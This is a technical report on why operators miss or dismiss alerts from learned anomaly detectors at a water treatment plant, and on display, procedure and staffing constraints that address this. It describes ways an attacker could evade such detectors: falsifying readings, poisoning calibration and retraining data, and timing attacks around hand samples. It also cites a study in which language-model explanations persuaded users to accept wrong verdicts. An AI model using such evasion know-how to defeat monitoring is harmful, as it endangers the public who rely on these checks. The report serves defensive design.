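Suppose a hand sample takes a technician half an hour. If one alert in 112 is true, technicians spend 56 hours on average sampling for each true alert. If one in 1,112 is true, they spend 556 hours, or about 14 working weeks. Sampling is worthwhile if catching an attack prevents harm that outweighs this time. Several hours of overdosed water could make many people ill, so sampling is easily justified in both cases.

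Stopping the dosing after every alert would still be a bad rule, because nearly every stop would send out under-treated water for no reason. Most alerts did not justify anything more drastic than taking a sample, but the operators were wrong to stop sampling for that reason.

This calculation is based on the consequences for the plant. For the operator, each sample means another call to an irritated technician. The attack that would justify these calls may never happen during that operator's shifts, so the operator can dismiss alerts for years and be right every time.

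### Experiments on the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the loss of response after repeated false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes it to very low alarm thresholds, which designers of safety systems set to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, so people trust the system less and may respond more slowly and less often.

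*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews earlier experiments on the effect. In some, researchers told participants that an alarm system was correct 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time, and the participants complied at roughly matching rates. If the water-plant operators did the same, they would act on about one alert in 112 and would almost certainly dismiss the true one, though that rate is far below the range in the experiments. People who lacked the information to check an alarm tended to comply with every alarm or ignore them all.

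Other experiments have had mixed results. Meyer's students kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports a driving experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates, and one in which false alarms had an advantage over perfect alarms because drivers who had learned to ignore the system suffered less when it missed something.

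Layman and Roden's own experiment is closer to the problem of a noisy detector. They recruited 52 people, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists at a university, to act as junior security analysts, and analysed the results of 51. Each alert concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. Participants used a guide that included typical travel times to decide whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst. Of the 50 alerts, 25 were false for one group and 43 (86 percent) for the other. Layman and Roden use "false alarm rate" to mean this share of alerts that are false, not the share of normal periods with an alert.

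| Median result | 50 percent of alerts false | 86 percent of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of true alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Precision: share of escalated alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time to finish | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The group with more false alerts was 40 percent slower, and its median precision was 47 percentage points lower (Layman and Roden write "47%"). Much of the drop in precision occurred because this group had so few true alerts to find. Even if it had escalated true and false alerts at the same rates as the other group, its precision would have been only about 40 percent. On average, both groups classified about three quarters of their alerts correctly.

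The difference in sensitivity was not statistically significant, so the experiment neither shows nor rules out that false alerts made people miss attacks. Each person in the noisier group had only seven true alerts, and that group's mean sensitivity was lower (69 percent against 78), although its median was slightly higher. Layman and Roden suggest that sensitivity may fall only when true alerts are very rare, since an earlier study of phishing emails found an effect when 99 percent of the emails were harmless. True alerts from the water plant's detector are about that rare even before the summer.

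Unlike the water-plant operators, participants who got more false alerts escalated too many alerts, and one explained that this was "so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Escalating took one click and had no downside for them. They had no other work to do, the session lasted about an hour, and they got no feedback on their decisions. The operators, by contrast, had weeks of normal hand samples to convince them that the alerts were false.

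### From security analysts to process operators

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, where staff monitor computer networks for attacks, and interviewed 21. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99 percent of the centre's alarms were false positives but "we still have to look at them". When the researchers asked what this meant, they found that most false positives were "benign triggers", in which the tool had correctly detected the condition it was looking for but the cause was legitimate. For instance, one tool kept finding outdated software that the customer had chosen to keep.

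The water plant's summer alerts are benign triggers too, because the pumps really are running in unusual combinations. An operator who calls them false may conclude that the detector is broken, when it is accurately reporting a change unrelated to any attack. An explanation of what was unusual would help the operator tell a benign trigger from a faulty detector. Some analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said they lost respect for tools that gave no reason for an alarm.

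But analysts under pressure do not always dismiss alarms. Those who monitored other companies' networks tended to report too many, partly to avoid looking incompetent or being fined. Like Layman and Roden's participants, they could pass a doubtful case to someone else. The study is small. Its participants came from seven centres, mostly in Britain, and only two of the people surveyed used tools based on machine learning.

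Differences in the number of alerts and the frequency of true ones limit how far these findings apply to process operators. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01 percent came from true attacks. Its analysts therefore saw between two and 13 true alerts a day, which regularly reminded them that attacks happen. The water-plant operators may go years without a true alert. They get only two or three alerts a day in the noisy summer and could check them all, so volume can't explain why they miss an attack, as it can for the analysts.

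Operators are probably more likely than analysts to dismiss an alert, because they have a plant to run and may do harm by responding too strongly, whereas reviewing alerts is an analyst's main job. But an operator can often find out whether an alert is real with a physical check, such as a hand sample, which has no equivalent for a suspicious login.

The low base rate of attacks affects both. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. The paper also defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. Control room operators may acknowledge every alert without investigating any, so a control room would have to adapt this measure, for example by counting the hand samples operators take to check alerts.

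The pipeline accidents are better evidence that process operators can disbelieve true alarms for hours, even when procedures require them to act. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because investigators studied them only after oil had leaked. Few studies have tested how operators respond to weeks of false alerts from a learned detector.

### The conflict between the two scenarios

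The control engineer can lower the detector's threshold to catch more attacks, but this also produces more false alerts. Designers have usually accepted more false alerts. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* observes that alarms in many fields produce too many false positives because people fear the consequences of a miss. The table compares three possible thresholds for the water plant, again assuming that an attack is under way in one hour out of 10,000.

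| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Attack hours missed | False alerts a year | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.60 | 0.001 | 40% | 9 | 1 in 18 |
| Original | 0.90 | 0.01 | 10% | 88 | 1 in 112 |
| Lower | 0.97 | 0.05 | 3% | 438 | 1 in 516 |

Lowering the original threshold cuts the share of missed attack hours from 10 percent to 3 percent. Because attacks are so rare, the detector would catch one more attack hour about every 16 years, but it would raise some 350 more false alerts every year, or about 5,700 for each extra attack hour caught.

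Lowering the threshold might still be worthwhile if operators continued to take a sample after every alert. If they are as likely to dismiss true alerts as false ones, the share of attack hours in which they act is the hit rate multiplied by the share of alerts they act on. At the original threshold, operators who acted on every alert would act in 90 percent of attack hours. To do as well at the lower threshold, they would have to act on at least 93 percent of alerts. By the third week of the noisy summer, operators were ordering samples after nine of 16 alerts. At that rate, they would act in 55 percent of attack hours with the lower threshold.

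## Constraints on what the operator's display must show

No threshold prevents both kinds of failure, so the analyst also has to consider what operators see. At the water plant, operators missed the underdose because the alert list was empty, and they missed the overdose because the true alerts looked like false ones. The information that would have helped them was different each night.

### From a cause to a testable requirement

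It is better to base each display constraint on a single cause in a loss scenario, such as a detector that has stopped while the empty alert list looks the same as before. The constraint could then require the display to change from "nothing unusual" to "not checked" within five minutes of a missed hourly check. An engineer can test this by stopping the detector before the 03:00 check and looking at the screen at 03:05. "The display must encourage appropriate trust" is a poor constraint because nobody could look at a screen and decide whether it complied.

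The analyst should record which loss scenario each constraint came from. If someone proposes a few years later to remove the "not checked" message to save screen space, the record will show which scenario would become possible again.

### What the detector has checked

At the water plant, the display needs at least four messages.

| Message | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual at 03:00 | The detector scored recent readings and found no rare combination |
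| Alert at 03:00 | The detector scored recent readings and found a rare combination |
| Not checked since 01:00 | The detector has stopped or lacks recent data, so its silence carries no information |
| Not covered | The detector never receives this signal |

An empty alert list can currently mean any of these except an alert. If the display used one symbol for both "nothing unusual" and "not checked", an unchecked hour would look about ten times safer than it is, given the good detector assumed earlier.

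The status message should depend on the detector's output, not merely on whether the detector is running. A message based on the time of the last completed score would reveal a program that was running but frozen, as FirstEnergy's alarm software was in 2003.

A detector can also produce scores on schedule using old data. If the flow meter's connection failed at 23:40, the 03:00 score might combine the current pump speed with a flow reading more than three hours old. The display should therefore show the age of the oldest reading used in the score. That age reveals a broken connection but not necessarily an attack, because an attacker who falsifies readings may also be able to falsify their timestamps.

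Operators can most easily understand what the detector covers if the display shows it on the plant diagram, next to the equipment concerned. The water plant's dosing controller would carry the label "settings not covered". A grid control room's display could mark the substations that send no data to the detector, and show a line as partly checked if only one end sends data.

IEC's alarm standard already has separate clauses on displays for alarms that are out of service, suppressed by design or "shelved", which means that an operator has temporarily hidden a nuisance alarm. According to the chemical engineers' guide *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (IChemE Safety Centre, 2021), a control such as a time limit then restores the alarm. If a night-shift operator mutes the detector, the display could likewise show "muted until 06:00" instead of an empty list.

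### An independent measurement beside the verdict

A status message cannot reveal a falsified data feed or an attack that the detector never learned to recognise. To notice either, the operator needs a measurement that the detector does not use.

The water plant's display could put three lines together:

- Disinfectant sensor: normal
- Detector: nothing unusual at 02:00 (uses this sensor)
- Last hand sample: normal, 31 hours ago

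The second line shows the operator that the detector's result does not independently confirm the sensor reading. The third line shows how long the plant has gone without independent confirmation. It would also have made the night shift's gradual drop in sampling visible on the screen.

The independent value must reach the operator by a separate route. If the sensor reading and the hand-sample result both pass through one server, an attacker who controls that server could alter both. The technician's phone call avoids this if the operator writes the result somewhere other than the control system. On a grid, the independent value might be a neighbouring utility's reading from the other end of the line.

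### Whether an alert should be an alarm

The overdose raises a different question, which is whether the alerts the detector raised should have sounded like alarms and appeared in the alarm list. The International Society of Automation publishes the American alarm standard, ISA-18.2. It still offers the 2016 edition but has begun work on a third version. The second edition of the international standard, IEC 62682, came out in 2022 with minor technical changes based on the 2016 American text.

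In ISA-18.2, an "alert" is a notification of an abnormal condition that requires assessment or action but does not meet the criteria for an alarm, one of which is the need for a timely response. This report has so far used the word more broadly. According to exida, notifications that should not be alarms include those meant for a maintenance technician or engineer and those where doing nothing has no imminent consequence.

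ISA's *Enhanced and Advanced Alarm Methods* (2012) observes that notifications from model-based predictive techniques are often alerts, either because they are not immediately urgent or because the system cannot treat them as alarms. The first reason may not apply to a detector that looks for tampering, since it may be responding to an attack already under way rather than predicting a future problem.

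The water plant can decide whether a message should be an alarm by asking what the operator should do and how soon. An unusual combination of readings around the dosing pump qualifies because the operator should take a hand sample before much more water leaves the plant. An odd reading from a pump at the far end of the site can wait for the maintenance team in the morning. The message "The detector has stopped" is harder to classify. exida's *To Be an Alarm or Not to Be* gives a system diagnostic that needs a response from maintenance as an example of an alert. But the water plant's operators must respond too if they have to take hand samples until someone repairs the detector.

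Standards also limit how many alarms an operator should receive. The IChemE guide, citing IEC, ISA and the equipment users' association EEMUA, sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator console. It rates about two in that time as "sub-optimal" and more than two as "poor". The target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator takes to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* converts these limits to daily totals: about 150 alarms is likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. It adds that over short periods the kind of response matters more than the number of alarms.

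Even in the noisy summer, the water plant's detector raised only 17 false alerts a week, or 2.4 a day. That is under 2 percent of the 144 alarms a day that the target allows, so the overall rate is no reason to keep them out of the alarm list. Two other measures in the IChemE guide are harder to meet:

- **Frequent alarms:** the ten most frequent alarms should together make up less than 1 percent of the total. If all the detector's alerts count as one alarm, they would exceed this by themselves at any plant that meets the target rate.
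- **Priority:** about 5 percent of alarms should have high priority, which is roughly seven a day at the target rate. High-priority alerts from the detector would use up a third of that, and nearly all would be false.

The IChemE Safety Centre bases the targets in its guide on large plants with a central control room and says that smaller plants may need to adjust them. It also warns that when alarms perform poorly on a stable plant, operators get into the habit of ignoring them. This is a good reason to give most of the detector's alerts low priority or keep them out of the alarm list.

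### A separate channel and who watches it

Operators have more reason to take each alarm seriously if the alarm list contains only conditions that need a response now. exida blames overloaded alarm systems partly on plants that use the list for everything an operator might need to know. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) covers notifications for operators and other staff, so a plant can send an alert about a faulty instrument directly to the person who will repair it.

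The second channel does not help operators if nobody watches it, or if the people who watch it do not tell them what it shows, as happened with FirstEnergy's IT staff in 2003. If the water plant's noisy detector sent its alerts to a screen that nobody opened at night, the night operator would see none of them.

The plant can log how long each alert waits before someone opens it. The main screen can show the number of unopened alerts and the age of the oldest. An alert about the dosing equipment can become an alarm if nobody opens it within 15 minutes. Even if every false alert became an alarm, the operators would receive fewer than two extra alarms a week at the false-alarm rate before the summer.

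This rule would not have helped during the overdose, when the operator opened each alert and dismissed it. An alert also has to give the operator a reason to act.

### Grading alerts by strength

An alert that is either on or off looks the same whether the score is just above the threshold or far beyond it. A third state lets the display separate weak signs from strong ones. *A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant* (2015) compared two-state and three-state alarms in a simplified process control simulation, with undergraduates as the operators. The experiment measured trust, compliance and diagnosis for two faults of different complexity. Students performed better with three-state alarms and trusted them more. This supports graded alarms, but greater trust is useful only when the alarms are reliable, and the students had not spent months receiving false alerts.

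The water plant could grade its alerts using the original and higher thresholds compared earlier. A score above the higher threshold would produce a strong alert, and a score between the two would produce a weak one. The hit rate for a grade is the share of attack hours with an alert of that grade.

| Grade | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | False alerts a year | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.001 | 9 | 1 in 18 |
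| Weak | 0.30 | 0.009 | 79 | 1 in 301 |

The detector makes the same errors as before, but operators can now tell the nine strong false alerts from the other 79. Strong alerts are rare enough to serve as alarms. Weak alerts still matter because they account for a third of the detected attack hours. An attacker might also choose an attack that produces only weak alerts, which would be easier to carry out if operators ignored them.

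The display should not show the score as a percentage of confidence. Operators could misread "99% anomalous" as a 99 percent chance of an attack, when it means only that the score is higher than 99 percent of normal scores. At this base rate, fewer than one in 100 such alerts would come from an attack. A count such as "higher than 996 of 999 normal hours" is harder to misread. If the display also shows the true odds, operators may act on alerts only about as often as they expect them to be real, so a message that most alerts are false might discourage them from ordering samples. The display should therefore put the odds next to how little effort a check takes.

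### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

Some detectors have a mathematical limit on false alerts. In *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems via Conformal Deep Autoencoder*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) combine conformal prediction, which sets thresholds with a known error rate, with a neural network that reconstructs the plant's readings.

The basic method needs a set of normal hours that engineers did not use to train the detector. They score these n hours and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen value α, they set the threshold at the score in position:

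k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 999 normal hours and an α of 1 percent, k is 990. If a new normal hour is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 1 percent however well or badly the neural network works.

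The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the new hour is like the earlier ones. At the water plant, customers used more water in summer, so data from 999 winter hours would not have guaranteed the false-alarm rate in summer. Yuan and Zhang address such changes by adjusting the threshold over time, and describe the resulting improvement in the guarantee as empirical.

An attacker can break the same assumption by tampering with the readings while the dose is normal. The affected hours would be unlike any in the calibration set, and the detector may raise alerts in far more than 1 percent of them. Altering the calibration data could do more lasting damage. If ten of the 999 hours had falsely high scores, the threshold would be no lower than the lowest of those ten. False alerts would stay within the limit, but the detector would miss every attack that scored below the threshold. Similarly, a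 threshold that adjusts itself may adjust to a gradual attack as it would to a change of season.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the false-alarm rate, and a detector that never raises an alert would meet that limit. The display should therefore not use a 1 percent limit to describe the detector as "99% reliable." It should show which months the calibration data came from and when the threshold last changed.

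### The evidence behind an alert

The water plant's vague alarm wording, "unusual combination of readings", gave the operator nothing to investigate except the reading the attacker had falsified. Alford and colleagues note that an alarm's text may not be enough to guide a response, and that the alarm system can link to further information. For a learned detector, that information could include the readings involved and how they differ from their expected values. Making security alerts look different, as Thron and colleagues require, would not supply this information.

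For *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit at the Boxberg power plant in Germany, using a detector and ten years of plant records. In September 2023 they interviewed five operators about it, who ranged from trainees to people with 40 years at the plant.

All five operators gave their highest rating to a chart of how much each signal contributed to an anomaly, because it would help them decide where to send a colleague. Most also gave the top rating to a graph of a signal's actual and expected values over time. Operators said that a list of related alarms would save them a search, although the researchers had doubted its value because the control system already displays those alarms. One suggestion was to replace coded sensor names with plain text, which would help less experienced staff in the field.

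In the interviews, operators said their screens were already full and suggested a separate screen, or a dashboard that they could open after an alert. One wanted the system to notify operators above a set score so that they would not have to watch it constantly, but they would then have to trust that no alert meant no problem. Operators also worried about a feature that let them reject an anomaly, because "chronic dissenters" would reject everything and cause true anomalies to disappear from future displays.

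These are opinions from interviews of about 15 minutes each, and the dashboard ran on exported data. Dix and colleagues did not test whether it improved decisions, and they were not studying attacks. The dashboard shows similar past anomalies, so that an operator might recognise a clogged mill from a fortnight ago. If an attack resembled a familiar fault, this feature could help the attacker by giving the operator a ready explanation for dismissing it.

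### Whether explanations identify the right sensor

A list of suspect signals is useful only if it includes the manipulated one. Fung and colleagues (2024) tested this with 156 manipulations, 67 from two water testbeds and the rest from a simulated chemical process. They ranked the signals by the size of the detector's error when it first responded. The top signal was the manipulated one in 39 percent of detected attacks with the best of five detectors and 8 percent with the worst. With the three neural-network detectors, the manipulated signal was in the top ten for 66 to 72 percent of the attacks they detected.

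Earlier research had looked more promising because it covered few attacks. One study correctly located eight of ten, and another tried only two. Fung and colleagues found that timing was part of the problem, because a detector that responded very early had little of the attack in its input, and by the time a late one responded, other equipment had reacted and looked abnormal too. A combination of ranking methods worked best, especially 25 to 50 seconds after detection. Attacks that made small changes or targeted equipment that switches between fixed states, such as valves, remained the hardest to trace.

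Seven practitioners, several of them security engineers, also rated the usefulness of sample lists on a five-point scale. They gave an average of 4.14 to a list of five signals that omitted the manipulated one 10 percent of the time, but only 1.29 to a list of two that omitted it 70 percent of the time. A list of all 34 signals, which could not omit the manipulated one, scored only 2.43. One participant suggested a maximum of ten sensors with few errors.

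Newer methods may do better. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' detector, for example, located every attack it detected. But its benchmark contained only seven attacks, and the earlier result of eight out of ten shows how little a small set can establish. Until a plant has tested its own detector on many kinds of attack, the display should call the list "readings furthest from expected" and avoid the word "cause". It should also update the list as more data arrive.

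### Explanations of wrong verdicts

A clear explanation can persuade people to accept a mistake. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with experience of AI to review 20 verdicts from a detector of attacks on drones. They chose the examples so that 14 verdicts were right and six were wrong, and so that the detector's stated confidence did not reliably show which. One group saw only the verdicts. Another could consult a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same evidence. Participants recorded a judgement before and after using their interface.

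| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Wrong first judgement corrected when the detector was right | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Right first judgement kept when the detector was wrong | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Users sometimes gave up correct judgements, most often in the conversational group. Both kinds of explanation still raised overall accuracy, because the detector was right more often than participants were without help. However, someone who accepted every verdict from the detector would have scored 0.70, and the conversational group did barely better despite having all the evidence available.

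Trust ratings were nearly the same for the two interfaces (4.23 for the conversation and 4.20 for the dashboard), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept without checking the data. They found statistically significant differences across the three groups as a whole but did not test the two interfaces directly against each other. The participants were not drone operators, and they reviewed past incidents rather than controlling a live system.

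The same thing could happen at the water plant during an overdose. Suppose an attacker has falsified both the disinfectant and flow readings, so that the pump's high speed appears to match a high flow. The detector raises no alert. The operator asks an assistant why, and it replies that the disinfectant is normal and the pump speed is right for the flow. This describes the data accurately, but not what is happening in the plant. The operator now has two apparent reasons for confidence, the lack of an alert and the assistant's explanation, and both are based on readings that the attacker controls.

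An explanation can also make a false alert more convincing. If it describes a dosing pump fault in detail, an operator may stop correct dosing without waiting for a sample.

Nguyen and colleagues propose "cognitive forcing functions", features that make people pause and think before they accept advice. At the water plant, the display could prompt the operator to record a judgement before it shows the explanation. This takes time, so it would suit a doubtful alert better than an obvious overdose. The explanation should also give the source of each reading it uses and an independent check that could prove it wrong.

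### Display constraints for the water plant

The table links each constraint to a cause in the two main scenarios or a variation of them. An engineer can run these checks on a test system without an operator. They establish that the display works as specified, which is necessary before testing whether operators act on it.

| Scenario and cause | Constraint | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Underdose: the detector has stopped, and the list looks normal | Show "not checked" within five minutes of a missed check | Stop the detector, then repeat with its process running but frozen |
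| Underdose: the detector is scoring old readings | Show the age of the oldest reading, and "not checked" if it exceeds one hour | Disconnect one sensor at a time |
| Underdose: the operator thinks the detector covers the dosing controller's settings | Label them "not covered" on the plant diagram | Compare the diagram with the detector's list of inputs after every update |
| Underdose: one false reading misleads both the operator and the detector | Show the latest hand sample and its age beside the verdict, using a separate route | Falsify the sensor reading and confirm that the sample result stays the same |
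| Underdose: an earlier shift muted the detector | Show who muted it and when the muting ends, and restore alerts automatically | Mute the detector and wait for the time limit |
| Overdose: true and false alerts have the same wording | List up to ten readings furthest from expected, with actual and expected values | Replay varied attacks and count how often the list includes the manipulated signal |
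| Overdose: the operator dismisses an alert because the disinfectant reading is normal | Mark that reading "unconfirmed" until a hand sample arrives | Raise an alert with a normal reading and acknowledge it; the mark must remain |
| Overdose: alerts go to a screen that nobody opens | Turn a dosing alert into an alarm after 15 minutes unopened | Leave a test alert unopened |
| Either: a changed threshold hides attacks or adds false alerts | Show the date and size of the last change and the months used for calibration | Change the threshold and compare the display with the engineer's record |
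| Either: an explanation supports a wrong verdict | Identify the source of each reading and name an independent check | Replay wrong verdicts and trace every statement to its source |

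## Constraints on procedures, staffing and training

A display can mark the disinfectant reading "unconfirmed", but someone still has to confirm it. The water plant's old procedure let the operator decide whether to take a hand sample, and on both nights the operator decided one was unnecessary.

### Why "remain vigilant" is not a constraint

An analyst should reject a rule such as "Operators shall remain vigilant", which a manager might add to the procedures after an attack like the underdose. The rule doesn't specify what event should prompt the operator to act or what action to take. An auditor cannot check compliance before an incident, and afterwards anyone can claim that the operator broke the rule.

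More vigilance would not have prevented the underdose either, because the operator would only have looked at the same false reading for longer. General suspicion is not enough, because the air-force officers who grew suspicious during a missed attack still disagreed widely about what to do.

A usable procedure constraint names an actor, a trigger, a time limit and a source of evidence that the attacker does not control. For the overdose, it could read:

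*When the detector raises an alert about the dosing equipment, the operator must order a hand sample within ten minutes, and may close the alert only after the technician has phoned in the result.*

If a sample takes half an hour, this rule would have exposed the overdose by 03:40. The laboratory found it at 07:00.

The operators' own rule that summer was to check the disinfectant reading whenever an alert arrived. The rule had all of these parts except evidence outside the attacker's control, so following it carefully made no difference.

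The constraint must also cover disagreement between two sources. On a transmission grid, the operator might have to phone the control room at the other end of a line within three minutes of an alert and compare readings. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operator received an unsolicited call of this kind and dismissed it. A better rule would require the operator to treat the more dangerous reading as true until a third source shows which is correct.

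### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives official advice on these procedures. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

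The agencies warn about both of the water plant's problems. They say AI may produce alarm errors, which add to operators' cognitive load, distract them and can lead to further mistakes, unnecessary shutdowns or safety incidents. They add that operators who depend too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

Several of their recommendations bear directly on procedures:

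- Train staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. The examples include vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and human senses.
- Write clear operating procedures for normal work, interventions and incidents, so that people know their roles.
- Learn the conditions in which the AI system fails, how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true ones.
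- Set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low.

By comparing false and true positives at the false-alarm rate from before the summer, the water plant could have predicted about 88 false alerts a year and, on average, less than one true alert. Staff who knew this in advance would have had no reason to conclude from a run of normal samples that the detector was broken.

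The advice on alternative sensors needs an addition for STPA-Sec, which is that the second reading must reach the operator by a separate route.

Most of the guidance sets goals and leaves plants to turn them into constraints. In a fictional example about predicting generator failures, the agencies give figures for network use (at most 80 percent of bandwidth), downtime (down by 25 percent) and maintenance costs (down by 15 percent). They require only that false alarms be "rare", provide context and not tire the operators. Engineers could easily disagree about what counts as "rare", which makes that requirement harder to test than the bandwidth limit.

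An NSA press release (2025) lists keeping a human in the loop for critical decisions among the guidance's main measures. The water plant already had a human in the loop on both nights, but the operator lacked a rule that led to independent evidence.

CISA and its partners state that their guidance creates no policies or requirements, so plants can choose whether to follow it.

### Samples that do not depend on the detector

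No alert arrived during the underdose, so a rule triggered by alerts would not have helped. The plant also needs a constraint triggered by the clock: *the technician must test a hand sample once in every shift, whatever the detector shows, and phone the result to the operator.*

If the technician samples at the same time in every eight-hour shift, an attacker who knows the schedule can start just after one sample and have almost eight hours until the next.

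Sampling at a random time in each shift makes this harder. An attacker who cannot see whether the technician has taken the sample does best to start in the middle of a shift. Half the time, that shift's sample is still to come and is taken an average of two hours later. Otherwise, the next sample is taken in the following shift, an average of eight hours later. The overall average wait for a sample is five hours.

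| Schedule | Average wait for a sample if the attacker chooses the best time to start | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Same time every shift | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Random time, hidden from the attacker | 5 hours | 16 hours |
| Random time, visible to the attacker | 12 hours | 16 hours |

Random sampling is worse than a fixed schedule if the attacker can see each result as the operator enters it. The attacker can then wait to act until a sample is taken at the start of a shift, when the next is 12 hours away on average. This is another reason to keep sample results off the control system. The plant can also limit the gap between samples to ten hours.

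On the night of the underdose, the operator sent the technician to repair a distant pump at 02:00. A sample due at 03:00 would have competed with that repair, and unless the procedure sets the priority, the operator has to choose under pressure. The sample should come first unless the other work is urgent, such as shutting off an overdosing pump by hand.

If the sample is outside the limits, the operator should order a second one at once to rule out a mistake. If the second sample confirms the result, the operator should have authority to switch to manual dosing without waiting for a manager. The pump rates for manual dosing should be kept on paper to guard against the altered procedure in Khan and Madnick's scenario.

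### Who owns an alert

When an alert reaches both the operator and the security team, each may assume that the other is dealing with it. CISA recommends defining roles clearly among everyone who builds, runs and uses an AI system, partly to avoid confusion after an incident. For the water plant, this means deciding who is responsible for each alert at any given time.

After a dosing alert, the operator can determine within the hour whether the water is safe, while the security team may need much longer to search the network for signs of tampering. The operator should therefore take responsibility for the alert first.

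| Time since the alert | Actor | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Operator | Order a hand sample and tell security that an alert is open |
| 45 minutes | Operator | If the sample is outside the limits, start correcting the dose and call security; if it is normal and the alert is still unexplained, hand the alert to security |
| 4 hours | Security lead | Report whether anyone has altered the plant's data or settings |
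| Next working day | Control engineer | Record the cause, or record the alert as unexplained |

A handover takes effect only when a named person in security accepts it. If nobody accepts it within 15 minutes, the operator remains responsible for the alert and calls the shift manager. A message left in an inbox does not count as a handover, because the operator would again be treating silence as confirmation.

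A normal sample shows only that the water is normal, so staff should not record the alert as false until someone has found a harmless cause.

Security staff and operators can also damage each other's work. Security staff might disconnect the dosing controller to contain an intruder and leave the pump running at the wrong rate, so they should have to get the operator's agreement first. An operator who restarts a suspect controller may erase evidence, as Schneider Electric says a loss of power did at the Saudi petrochemical plant. Unless the water is unsafe, the operator should leave the controller switched on until security staff have copied its memory.

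A small plant may have no security staff at night. The practitioners Fung and colleagues interviewed already struggled with diagnosis, so a posted phone number alone is a weak safeguard. The staffing constraint should require a named on-call person who understands control equipment and has agreed to answer within 15 minutes.

### Muting, retuning and doing without the detector

The people who work with a noisy detector have the strongest reason to quieten it. The plant's rules can allow this while requiring that something else do the detector's work.

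An operator could mute the detector only until the end of the shift, and only after arranging for a manual sample every two hours. At handover, the outgoing operator would have to report the muting, and the incoming operator would have to decide whether to continue it. The extra sampling would make muting less tempting.

The control engineer is responsible for changing the threshold, and should first replay recorded attacks and write down the expected hit rate and false-alarm rate. Someone from security should approve the change, which should lapse after 90 days unless both the engineer and the approver renew it. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran's study of exclusions in detection rules found that most were still in force after three years, which is a reason to set an expiry date.

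CISA and its partners advise updating models with new plant data to reduce false positives and false negatives, but they also list data poisoning, the corruption of training data, as a threat. The engineer should therefore retrain the model on a week's data only if the hand samples and laboratory tests from that week agree with the sensor. This check gives the engineer evidence from outside the control system, though it does not prove that every other signal was genuine.

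The guidance also suggests that contracts specify when AI features can be switched off, "with control given to the operator". "Operator" here means the company that runs the infrastructure, so the person on shift needs to be told separately what they may switch off.

The water plant can easily follow the advice to go back to non-AI systems when the detector stops. If the display shows "not checked", the operator orders a sample at once and then another every two hours until the detector is running again.

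Poor performance is harder to recognise. The plant can count false alerts. Before the summer it received fewer than two a week, and if the detector's errors were independent, six or more in a week would happen by chance only about once every two or three years. In the noisy summer it happened every week. The control engineer could be required to investigate within seven days whenever the weekly count reaches six. The plant may not know about missed attacks, so it has to estimate the hit rate by replaying attacks, perhaps every three months and after each update.

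The analyst should also ask whether an attacker would benefit from triggering the fallback. If the plant switched off the detector after six false alerts, an attacker could provoke six and then lower the dose undetected. If the plant instead responds with more hand samples and an engineer's attention, provoking false alerts makes the attack harder.

### The cost of checking

If each hand sample takes half an hour of a technician's time, the constraints cost this much:

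| Check | Samples | Technician's time |
|---|---|---|
| One in every shift | 1,095 a year | 548 hours a year |
| After every alert, before the summer | 88 a year | 44 hours a year |
| After every alert, during the summer | 17 a week | 8.5 hours a week |
| Every two hours while the detector is out | 12 a day | 6 hours a day |

At the original false-alarm rate, the scheduled samples take more than 12 times as long as the samples after alerts. A manager looking for savings would probably cut them first, although they are the only check here that would have caught the underdose. Sampling every two hours takes up most of a technician's working day. A plant could manage that for a day or two, but should bring in a second technician for a longer outage.

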